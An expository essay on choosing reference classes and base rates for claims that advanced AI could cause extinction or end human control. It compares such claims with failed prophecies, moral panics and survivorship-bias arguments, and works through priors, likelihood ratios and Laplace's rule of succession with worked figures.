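# Choosing the reference class for AI risk claims: base rates for predictions of epochal change

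## Reference classes, base rates and what an AI risk claim asserts

An AI risk claim is the claim that advanced AI may, within decades, cause human extinction or end human control of the future. Skeptics often reply that people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times, so this prediction deserves about as much belief as the earlier ones turned out to merit. They are choosing a set of past cases, counting how many went a certain way, and applying that frequency to AI. Someone else can choose a different set, such as the arrival of more capable species in places where less capable ones lived, and get a much higher number. Part of the dispute over AI risk is therefore about which past cases count as similar. Philosophers and statisticians had terms for this kind of dispute long before it involved AI.

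Suppose a builder promises to finish a house extension by the end of June, and the homeowner wants to know how likely a delay is. She learns that 35 of the last 50 extensions in her town finished late. Those 50 jobs are her *reference class*, the set of past cases to which she compares the new one. The *base rate* is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome, so the base rate for lateness is 70%. A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before weighing the evidence specific to it, so hers is also 70% if she starts from the base rate. She takes the *outside view* when she estimates from the record of similar cases and sets aside the details of her own. The builder probably takes the *inside view*, which means estimating from the details and causal mechanisms of the case itself. The builder might reason that the foundations need two weeks and the roof three, that the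 windows are on order, and that the work will therefore be done by the end of June with time to spare.

Base rates and priors are easy to confuse. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes them. Base-rate data are defined by their content, which is how similar cases turned out, while a prior is defined by when it is held, which is before new evidence arrives. The homeowner could have started with a hunch and learned about the 50 extensions later. Similarly, a person can hold a prior of 1 in 1,000 on an AI risk claim without basing it on any counted cases.

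### One case, many classes

The extension also belongs to other classes, such as this builder's jobs, extensions to old houses, and jobs begun in a wet spring, and each may have its own rate of delay. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Venn imagined that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it. These statistics can both be true, but for John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, the first suggests staying away from Madeira and the second suggests going.

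Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher of science, proposed in the 1940s that one should use the narrowest class for which adequate statistics exist. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) illustrates this rule with a baseball game in which the New York Mets are playing at home, Dwight Gooden will pitch and Keith Hernandez will bat. There are records of how often the team wins at home and how often it wins at home with Gooden pitching, but not of how often it wins when Hernandez plays. Under Reichenbach's rule, the reference class is therefore home games with Gooden pitching. The class cannot be narrowed indefinitely, because the narrowest possible class contains only the game whose outcome one is trying to predict.

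The rule doesn't help with John Smith. Neither Englishmen nor consumptives are a subset of the other, and nobody in Venn's example has counted consumptive Englishmen in Madeira. Even when one class does contain another, choosing the narrower one can leave too few cases to rely on. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher forecasting the sales of a new book. Hardcover novels are a large class with a well-measured spread of sales, but they are very mixed. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new book's sales may well fall outside their range. Books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

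It is tempting to blame all this on one theory of probability, frequentism, which identifies probabilities with frequencies in a class. The philosopher Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the rival theories run into some version of it as well:

- On the classical theory, probability is the ratio of favourable cases to equally possible ones. The answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities.
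- On the logical theory, probability measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The answer depends on which evidence one counts, and on the language that describes it.
- On the propensity theory, probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. One still has to decide which features belong to the set-up.
- On the subjective theory, probability is a person's degree of belief. A radical subjectivist allows any coherent set of beliefs and escapes the problem, but only by giving up any account of why those beliefs should guide action. Once the theory demands that beliefs respect known frequencies or chances, the question of which frequencies returns.

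Hájek concludes that conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, is the basic notion. On this view, there is a probability that Smith benefits given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, but no unconditional probability that he benefits. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, though Smith still has to decide which conditional probability to act on.

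Later work has mostly reached similar conclusions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that changing the interpretation of probability solves nothing, because the issue is which objective considerations should constrain belief. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, extends the point to every probability, even the odds on a die, because every prediction starts from a simplified description of the case. Höltgen's medical example is Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. They presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how such women fared, but other doctors might have described her differently.

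*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across many predictions made together, but cannot solve it for one individual. A car insurer can sort a million drivers into categories and check the categories against next year's accidents. An AI risk claim concerns a single future, so no such check is available. This allows *reference class tennis*, in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion.

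### Why forecasters trust base rates

Although the choice of reference class is hard to settle, it is worth starting from one, mainly because people who skip this step make a predictable mistake. Kahneman and Tversky observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take even after repeatedly running late, and they named this tendency the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but the error often persists even when underestimates are penalized. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that planners allow little for any one mishap because each is unlikely. A building, for example, finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds and so on. But ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance of at least one. Planners can account for this by asking how long similar projects usually take, without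 having to foresee which mishap will occur.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes the best-known example of a forecast that ignored its reference class, which was his own team's. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Yet his own estimate had been in line with everyone else's, because he had never connected what he knew of other teams to his own. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match with Fox's figures a fluke and doesn't offer it as evidence. He claims only that,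 with a properly chosen class, the outside view indicates roughly where the answer lies.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, applied the argument to business decisions. Managers treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that when people apply the inside and outside views with equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate." In 2005, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association encouraged its members to use reference class forecasting alongside their traditional methods, and singled out non-routine projects as ones that benefit from it.

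A larger body of evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community has sponsored since 2010. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic questions, and the organisers scored the forecasts against what happened. The Good Judgment Project, a university team that included the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won every year of the first series by a wide margin. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list training in probabilistic reasoning among five reasons for the win in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. In the project's experiments, forecasters randomly assigned to a training session of up to an hour beat untrained forecasters by 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The training checklist began with base rates but included other advice, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of base rates.

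Trained forecasters who reported using base rates more often were also more accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, thought this evidence far from decisive because it relied on people ticking boxes about their own reasoning. They built a text classifier to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. The best forecasters, including the "superforecasters" (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions), used comparison classes more. This evidence is firmer but still partly correlational, because people who are good at forecasting for other reasons may also be more likely to look up past cases.

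The tournament questions closed after several weeks to more than a year. In a 2019 tournament that Karvetski and colleagues describe, 70% of the questions concerned politics and international relations, and 4% concerned technology. The two sample technology questions were whether a nuclear or radiological incident above a set severity would occur within three months, and whether Telecom Italia and another firm would announce a deal. Nobody in these tournaments forecast the effects of an unprecedented technology over several decades.

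Kahneman and Tversky described this limit in 1977. They wrote that some problems are essentially unique, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukemia or the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. Long-range forecasts always lack directly relevant base-rate data, since the relevant cases also lie in the future. Kahneman and Tversky suggested instead predicting a quantity that does have a record, such as cost overruns rather than costs, but said that nobody had yet tested their procedures systematically.

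One of those procedures matters especially for claims about extreme outcomes. Say an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, in a category that averages 4,000. The editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, which Kahneman and Tversky turn into a predictability score of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1). They keep only that fraction of the distance from the average:

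4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An expert could object that this method will almost never predict something beyond all previous experience. Kahneman and Tversky agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, which is usually a bad trade. It surely is for book sales. But failing to predict human extinction would be so much worse than falsely predicting it that their reply no longer settles what to do, though it still bears on what to believe.

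### The parts of an AI risk claim

An AI risk claim contains several assertions. Someone builds AI with the capacity to transform the world; this happens by a certain date; the AI does transform the world; and the change is catastrophic for people. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so strictly speaking the term already includes the effect. It still helps to hold capacity and effect apart, because a capable technology can stall on cost, law or lack of demand. With the date folded into the first factor, the probability of the whole is a product:

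P(capable AI by the date) × P(transformation, given capable AI) × P(catastrophe, given transformation).

The breakdown matters because forecasters can reach the same total for different reasons. For example, if one forecaster puts the three factors at 90%, 90% and 2%, and another puts them at 10%, 40% and 40%, both arrive at about 1.6% despite disagreeing on every factor. A history of technologies arriving decades late should make the first forecaster less confident about the date, but it should change the second's estimate very little. A history of what dominant species did to their neighbours bears only on the last factor, which the first forecaster puts at 2%.

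The economist Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), worked through several such histories for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas. He estimated separate rates for human extinction and for the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control. His classes give from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for control of resources. Neither outcome quite matches an AI risk claim. Extinction excludes a permanent loss of control that people survive, and AI could in principle control most resources and still leave people better off. Some records give a risk per year, as with asteroids, and others a risk per event, as with inventions. Converting one into the other requires assuming how often the events occur.

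Breaking the claim up also shows that both sides can use the planning research, because it counts against any outcome that requires every one of a series of conditions to be met. A skeptic may say that catastrophe is such an outcome, since it requires every factor in the product. A worried person may say the same of the plan to keep very capable AI under control, since it has to survive every mishap.

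### Claims and events

People compare AI with both past predictions and past events. A *class of claims* is a set of past predictions, and its base rate is the share that came true. For a *class of events*, the base rate is how often the outcome followed, whether or not anyone predicted it.

How often predictions of an event come true can differ greatly from how often the event happens. People who predict the day and place of a great earthquake have a dismal record, yet an earthquake of magnitude 8 or above strikes somewhere about once a year. Their failures are a good reason to ignore the next such prediction, but no reason to expect fewer earthquakes.

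A reference class of claims suits a reader who knows only that someone has made the claim, because it measures how well people who make such claims tell true from false. A reader who can examine the argument or look at the world directly has more evidence. The record of past claimants still has some value for that reader, since many failed predictions also came with arguments that persuaded intelligent people.

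### From prior to verdict

Specific evidence changes the prior through the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, which can then be converted back into a probability. For example, a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the odds to 20 to 999, which is a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2%.

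| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after a ratio of 20 | Updated probability | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 20 to 999 | about 2% | 999 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 20 to 99 | about 17% | 99 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 20 to 9 | about 69% | 9 |

Two people can therefore read the same arguments, agree exactly on their strength, and still finish at 2% and 69%, only because they started from different reference classes. Freitas-Groff recommends this kind of update, with base rates as a starting point and arguments moving the odds. However, if someone picks a high-rate class *because* AI may exceed human intelligence, they have already counted that fact, and counting it again in the likelihood ratio makes the final probability too high.

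Another difficulty is that the outcome in question may never have happened. A base rate of 0 out of 100 would, taken literally, make the 101st case impossible, and no evidence could ever change that, because zero times any ratio is zero. The *rule of succession*, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at

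(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For 0 successes in 100 trials, the formula gives 1/102, or about 1%. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial all values of that chance were equally plausible. Statisticians write the second assumption as Beta(1, 1). Freitas-Groff uses Beta(0.5, 0.5) instead, which puts more weight on chances close to zero or one. The formula then becomes (*s* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1), which gives 0.5/101, or about 0.5%, for 0 successes in 100 trials.

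Deciding what counts as a trial can change the estimate by much more than the gap between 1% and 0.5%. With 10 trials the rule of succession gives about 8%, and with 1,000 about 0.1%. Freitas-Groff applied his version to inventions that had once seemed threatening, none of which caused extinction. He counted them both as broad categories and one by one, and the same history gave him estimates from 0.61% to 6.33% for the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction. Applying the likelihood ratio of 20 from the table raises those two figures to about 11% and 57%.

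## The comparison with failed prophecies and moral panics

The most familiar reference class for AI risk claims is failed predictions of the end of the world. Hilary of Poitiers, a French bishop, expected it in 365. The German mathematician Michael Stifel calculated that Judgement Day would begin at eight in the morning on 19 October 1533. The followers of William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, a day historians call the Great Disappointment. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions and places warnings about AI in the same tradition. The base rate for this class of predictions is zero so far.

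### The case for scoring AI risk as prophecy

Skeptics define this class in different ways. Some include every belief that a new world is coming, whether good or evil, and count no successes among them. A narrower definition includes only the claims most similar to the worry about AI, namely that a being with god-like powers will arrive, perhaps within decades, and that what people do beforehand will decide whether they get paradise or ruin. This definition excludes ordinary forecasts of change. It also doesn't mention technology, which is the most obvious difference between AI and the returning Messiah of religious prophecy.

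Skeptics have a good reason for that omission, because every prophecy has something that sets it apart. The Millerites calculated their date from scripture. Astrologers used their own calculations to forecast a great flood for February 1524, which sent some 20,000 Londoners to higher ground. If each group can narrow the reference class by its favourite detail, every prophecy ends up in a class of its own and no record counts against it. The outside view is useful because it compares cases by features that an outsider can see, before anyone explains why this case is special.

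Failed prophecies have also persuaded able people. John Napier, who invented logarithms, worked out from the Book of Revelation that the world would probably end between 1688 and 1700. If false prophecies regularly convince such people, finding a prophecy convincing is weak evidence that it is true. Someone who has often heard good arguments for false conclusions may sensibly refuse to act on an argument even if they can't refute it. These skeptics also give little weight to surveys in which AI researchers say they are worried, because a survey of learned Millerites would have supported their prediction that Christ would return in 1844.

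Some alarming forecasts meet this standard. Climate scientists can point to decades-old models that projected the warming observed since, and Miller could not have offered comparable evidence. People who warn about AI can offer some evidence of this kind about how capable AI systems have become, but not about extinction or the permanent loss of human control, because neither has happened.

### Apocalyptic structure as evidence

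Some scholars think AI predictions resemble prophecies in their content as well as their poor record. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular science books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. He found that both feature alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. In the AI version, people transfer their minds into machines, gain greater mental powers and become immortal because they can copy themselves without limit.

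Thelot divides the story into six stages. The AI version involves superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and the alignment problem of getting such a system to pursue the goals people intend.

| Stage | In Christian prophecy | In writing about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | A world of sin and suffering | Flawed bodies and minds |
| Prophecy | Revelation foretells the end | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
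| Tribulation | Disasters, deception and social collapse | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | Divine and demonic forces meet in battle | A misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone |
| Intervention | Christ returns and defeats the Antichrist | Researchers solve the alignment problem |
| Utopia | A new heaven and a new earth | Abundance and digital immortality |

Thelot infers from these similarities that the warnings deserve less attention from policymakers and are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties." The inference is hasty, because a story can follow a familiar pattern and still be true. A doctor who tells a heavy smoker to quit or die also describes a corrupted state, a coming judgement and a path to salvation, and the doctor's warning is sound.

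Shared structure can still be indirect evidence. If people find this kind of story gripping whatever the facts are, they would probably tell it about AI even if AI were harmless. Suppose someone starts with a 1 in 100 prior that the danger is real, and thinks widespread alarm about AI had a 90% chance of arising if it is and a 5% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 18, so the alarm raises the probability to about 15%. If they then learn how readily people believe in apocalypses and change the 5% to 50%, the ratio falls to 1.8 and the probability to about 1.8%.

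So a psychological explanation for other people's alarm can remove most of its value as evidence. It cannot lower the probability below the original 1 in 100, because that would require alarm to be less likely when the danger is real than when it is not. It also does not affect other evidence, including the arguments themselves and experiments on AI systems.

Some evidence suggests that people are prone to apocalyptic beliefs. For *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive global risks*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans, nearly a third of whom said the world would end within their lifetime. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it perceived more risk from the economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological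 threats in the survey. They also supported more extreme action against those threats. A general sense of doom would explain why the same people worry about such different things. But worry about a particular threat could also lead to the belief, since someone who has studied nuclear weapons or climate change might conclude that the end is near. The survey did not examine whether the beliefs were accurate, and it cannot show that AI researchers' worries come from a general sense of doom.

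Apocalyptic belief does not always produce alarm. In the same research, people who thought that divine forces control the end were less likely to support preventive measures. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) also finds the millennial impulse in secular movements such as revolutionary socialism and fascism, which appealed to science, the people or the state instead of prophecy. He argues that such thinking can lead people to underestimate catastrophic risks as well as overestimate them. He therefore recommends separating these biases from grounded assessments of risk, and does not treat their presence as a reason to dismiss the risk.

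The structural parallel also fits hopes for AI better than fears of it. The writers Geraci describes look forward to leaving their bodies and living in a virtual world. An AI risk claim includes neither purified bodies nor a promised kingdom. Thelot completes the six stages by taking the prophecy and the utopia from people who expect AI to go well and the existential risk from people who fear it. Some people hold both views because they think superintelligence would bring either abundance or extinction. But someone who says only that AI may kill everyone is predicting the catastrophe without the paradise that follows it in the religious story. If resemblance to religion is a reason for suspicion, it applies at least as strongly to the promise of a technological paradise.

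### Coffee, books and television

A secular version of the argument uses moral panics. People once feared that coffee houses would undermine the social order and that television would ruin reading. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates argues that writing will weaken memory. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. The world survived these innovations and arguably gained from them, so perhaps it will gain from AI too.

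One failed fear proves almost nothing about AI. A skeptic who looks for an example will find one whether AI is dangerous or safe, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A fear drawn at random from all of history would be slightly more informative. The same problem arises when people who warn about AI rely on a single anecdote, such as Ernest Rutherford dismissing atomic energy the day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

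The skeptic can say that coffee is just one of many false alarms, including the panics over marijuana and violent video games. That is a better argument, but people have also worried too little about real dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol, the opioid OxyContin and the growing tension in Europe before 1914. To use the coffee case as a rule of thumb, the skeptic has to show that false alarms greatly outnumber neglected dangers.

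Strictly, the base rate for warnings is the share of all warnings that came true. A correct warning counts as a success even if some people ignored it, but a danger that nobody mentioned in advance is left out. Calculating this rate would require a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out, and neither side offers one.

Some writers go further and dispute that the warnings in the original examples were wrong. Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses in 1675 because he thought people plotted against the government in them, and people did later use them to organise during the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. Textile machines did put weavers out of work, and few people now learn epic poems by heart. On this account, the people who gave the warnings often foresaw the change. Later generations call them wrong because they like what replaced the old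 world, but someone who valued recited poetry above libraries would still think Socrates had a point about writing.

The objection to this reading is that its examples are as hand-picked as the coffee example. Some opponents of same-sex marriage predicted that the law would go on to permit bestiality, and some critics of the game Dungeons & Dragons thought it would turn children into Satanists. Neither happened. The accurate warnings were about lost skills, lost jobs and changing morals, and foreseeing harms of that size is little evidence that anyone can foresee extinction.

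The objection is fair, but it also counts against the coffee argument, since few people thought that coffee would kill everyone. The examples are more useful for showing how to score a warning. Many warnings contain both a mechanism, such as "people will plot in coffee houses", and a verdict, such as "society will collapse". In several of these cases, the mechanism came about but the verdict did not. If that pattern is typical, it gives little reason to doubt that AI will transform the world, but more reason to doubt that the transformation will be catastrophic.

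### Testing the zero

The record of religious prophecy looks firmer, because it has so many failures and no successes. Under the rule of succession, 0 successes in 200 trials gives the next prediction a 1/202 chance of success, or about 0.5%. But the formula treats the predictions as 200 separate trials, and many are closely related. The American radio preacher Harold Camping accounts for six dates between 1994 and 2011. Herbert W. Armstrong, who founded the Worldwide Church of God, gave four. Most of the other predictions also rest on the Bible, often on the same few passages. Their failure is strong evidence against predicting from the Bible, but weaker evidence against methods that don't use it. If the 200 predictions came from only 20 independent methods, and each method counted as one trial, the rule would give 1/22, or about 5%.

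The base rate also depends on how strictly predictions are scored. Many Europeans took the Black Death of 1346 to 1351 as a sign of the end times. This counts as a failed prophecy because the Last Judgement did not follow, but the plague killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, so people who thought their world was ending were partly right. A class made up of warnings of mass death, whatever else they predicted, would have a base rate above zero.

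Widening the class to all beliefs in a coming new world creates a different problem, because it becomes easy to confuse events with claims. Critics reply that the success rate cannot be zero, since the agricultural and industrial revolutions did create new worlds. But the class consists of claims, so these revolutions count as successes only if someone predicted them, and then the count must also include everyone who predicted a revolution that never came. Critics make the same mistake when they cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs as a counterexample to the failed prophecies, since the conquest certainly ended a world but was an event rather than a prediction.

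Narrowing the reference class can greatly raise the base rate. *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo's reply to people who dismiss AI risk as doomsday prophecy, counts only the doomsday claims that a large fraction of the relevant experts supported. It lists four: a Malthusian crisis in which population outgrows food, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. It scores the first as false and the other three as true but wholly or mostly averted because people acted on the warnings.

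A strict skeptic would score all four as failures, since none of the catastrophes happened. The table shows how much these decisions matter. Its last column uses the likelihood ratio of 20 from earlier.

| Class and scoring | Successes | Rule of succession | After a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the end, each counted separately | 0 of 200 | about 0.5% | about 9% |
| Predictions of the end, grouped into 20 methods | 0 of 20 | about 5% | about 49% |
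| Expert-backed claims, counting only catastrophes that occurred | 0 of 4 | about 17% | 80% |
| Expert-backed claims, counting averted dangers as true | 3 of 4 | about 67% | about 98% |

The figures for expert-backed claims deserve little trust. Petillo compiled the list from memory and admits that the scoring is subjective. With only four cases, the result depends mostly on the formula's starting assumption that all chances are equally plausible, so it gives 17% even if none of the claims came true. Scoring averted dangers as true estimates the chance that a warning describes a real danger, whereas scoring only catastrophes as true estimates the chance that disaster follows after people have responded. An AI risk claim could therefore describe a real danger even if no catastrophe follows.

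It can be hard to tell an averted danger from an imaginary one. Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that computers storing the year as two digits would fail at midnight, and some expected society to break down. Very little happened. Skeptics observe that countries that spent little on repairs also had few problems. The usual reply is that those countries depended less on old computers and benefited when companies elsewhere fixed shared software. Serious failures in a country that spent little on repairs would have settled the question more clearly than their absence did. Either way, the most extreme predictions were almost certainly wrong, because society kept functioning even though engineers did not repair every system.

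The choice of reference class is not arbitrary, although some critics deny that any class can settle a question so far from past experience. Religious prophecies become a less relevant comparison once a listener knows how a prediction was made, because most of the failed prophecies share a method that AI researchers do not use.

### Correct predictions that nobody can record

The zero has a more basic problem, which is that nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The success rate of such predictions is therefore zero in every history that anyone can read, however much insight the people who made them had. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of judging from survivors alone. A similar bias affects estimates of how often natural catastrophes occur.

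The astronomer Milan Ćirković illustrated it with a toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let *P* be the probability that a certain catastrophe struck during some past period, and *Q* the probability that human observers exist today if it did. Assume for simplicity that they certainly exist if it did not. Among the possible histories that contain observers, the share in which the catastrophe struck is

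*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If the catastrophe had a 50% chance of striking and left a 10% chance (*Q*) that human observers would exist afterwards, the chance that any observers find it in their past is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Observers who estimate the risk from their own past will typically underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as *Q* shrinks, and when *Q* is zero, no observer finds the catastrophe in the record. In 2010, Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow." "Anthropic" refers to the fact that observers can find only histories compatible with their own existence.

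In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Bostrom had made a related point about physics experiments. Some people feared that colliding heavy ions in a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, or even the observable universe. Similar collisions occur in nature, but Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the Earth's long survival doesn't show they are safe, because observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They looked instead at when the Earth formed. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before a catastrophe had destroyed their planets. The Earth formed relatively late, which suggests that such events happen less than about once in a billion years.

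### Whether survival is still evidence

Survival can still be evidence despite this real bias. Suppose a man learns that as a baby he swallowed a handful of pills, which were either vitamins or a poison that kills 99% of the babies who take it. He could never have observed his own death, but his survival is surely good evidence that the pills were vitamins, because it is 100 times more likely if they were.

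The same reasoning is powerful when applied to humanity. If the risk of extinction over the past ten centuries was 1% per century, the chance of surviving all ten was about 90%. If the risk was 50% per century, the chance was about 0.1%, so survival favours the lower risk by more than 900 to 1. Someone who thinks that survivors must take their own existence as given would set this ratio at 1 and learn nothing about the risk from our survival. They can point out that in a universe with many inhabited planets, some species will survive at either level of risk, and every species that looks back will find that it survived. The critic answers that we also know that our own species survived. They disagree about which of these facts to treat as the evidence, and no experiment would settle the question.

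Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, took a more practical approach and asked how large the bias could be. They first estimated limits on the extinction rate without correcting for the bias. If the annual extinction rate is a constant μ, the probability of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given our species about a 10% chance of surviving that long, and a risk of 1 in 14,000 about a one in a million chance. They conclude that the annual risk from all natural causes together is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Using the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

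They then added the bias to the model. A species must survive long enough to develop science before it can study its own past, so they modelled how long science takes to develop. In the simplest version, it develops by chance, with the same probability every year. Slow development makes little difference to the bounds, which loosen by less than a factor of two even if science would take more than 20 billion years to appear on average.

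If extinction rates are high, only species that develop science quickly will develop it at all. Suppose that a species typically dies out after 1,000 years and that developing science takes a million years on average. Very few species would ever develop science, and those few would have done so after about 1,000 years. Humans have a long past, which remains evidence against a high extinction rate even after allowing for the fact that only a species that survived could observe its past.

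The bias becomes severe only if science almost never arrives early. In the extreme case, if every species needed exactly 195,000 years to develop science, all observers would have a long past regardless of the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some communities in Africa produced art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Science could conceivably have started much earlier too, although dating fossils requires far more knowledge than making art.

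Species whose survival was not necessary for human observers to exist provide a firmer check. The highest fossil-based estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, well within their bounds for humans. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. If our ancestors had survived mainly through luck, their past should contain narrow escapes. The best-known candidate is the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* mentions a speculative hypothesis that the eruption left about 1,000 humans alive. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and genetic evidence that most great apes had no population crash at the time.

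Survivorship bias is therefore a weak reason to ignore humanity's long record of surviving natural risks. But a skeptic cannot apply the resulting bounds to AI, because they cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Our ancestors survived asteroids and volcanoes for 200,000 years, but they never faced advanced AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee exists for new dangers, and they list artificial general intelligence among the technologies whose risks we should be cautious about dismissing.

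### Failures that survivorship does not excuse

Most of the prophecies, by contrast, would have left plenty of witnesses if they had come true. Camping announced that God would take about 3% of the world's population to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that the world would end five months later. Had he been right about May, the other 97% would still have been on Earth to notice. A returning Messiah or a thousand-year kingdom would be hard to miss, and people elsewhere could have reported a flood in London. When these events didn't happen, that was ordinary evidence against the people who predicted them.

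Selection effects also don't explain the failure of secular predictions of partial disaster. In *The Jupiter Effect* (1974), John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann warned that an alignment of the planets could set off a great earthquake on California's San Andreas Fault in 1982. Plenty of people would have survived to confirm it. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in *Science* that the human population would become infinite on about 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had in the past. The population followed that curve until about 1993, then fell below it, and is now a little over eight billion. Von Foerster's prediction was conditional on the trend continuing, so its failure counts against the extrapolation more than against the arithmetic.

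The excuse has limits even for predictions of total extinction. If each of 200 independent predictions had a 10% chance of coming true, humanity would have had less than one chance in a billion of surviving them all. Anyone who accepts the reasoning about the pills must therefore conclude that such predictions are rarely right. Those failures are uninformative only if survival counts for nothing as evidence, and in that case humanity's long past is not evidence that asteroids are rare either.

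Warnings about AI contain both kinds of prediction. Nobody could record a correct forecast of extinction, but forecasters who expect extinction by a certain date usually expect other events first, such as AI that can do most jobs or serious accidents that don't kill everyone. If those earlier events don't happen on time, survivorship bias cannot explain the failed predictions, because people would have been alive to record successful ones.

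## The argument that any one century is unlikely to be special

Skeptics can also use stretches of time, rather than predictions, as the reference class and ask how likely it is that we live in the decisive one. The American essayist Freddie deBoer gave a simple version of this argument in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024). Humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer conservatively assumes that they will last another 50,000. Someone who lives to 100 would then see one part in 3,000 of human history. deBoer asks why we should expect that part to contain the most important period, or even a particularly important one. He gives the share as 0.33%, but the correct figure is 0.033%, which strengthens his argument.

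The name comes from the Copernican principle in cosmology, which holds that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. deBoer wants commentators, especially on AI, to assume by default that they don't live at a privileged time either. He accepts that some people must live at such a time, but he calls the claim that we do extraordinary and says it needs extraordinary evidence. He also argues that our own time would feel momentous whether or not it was, because we experience everything from our own point of view. He repeated this argument a year later in *The Rage of the AI Guy*.

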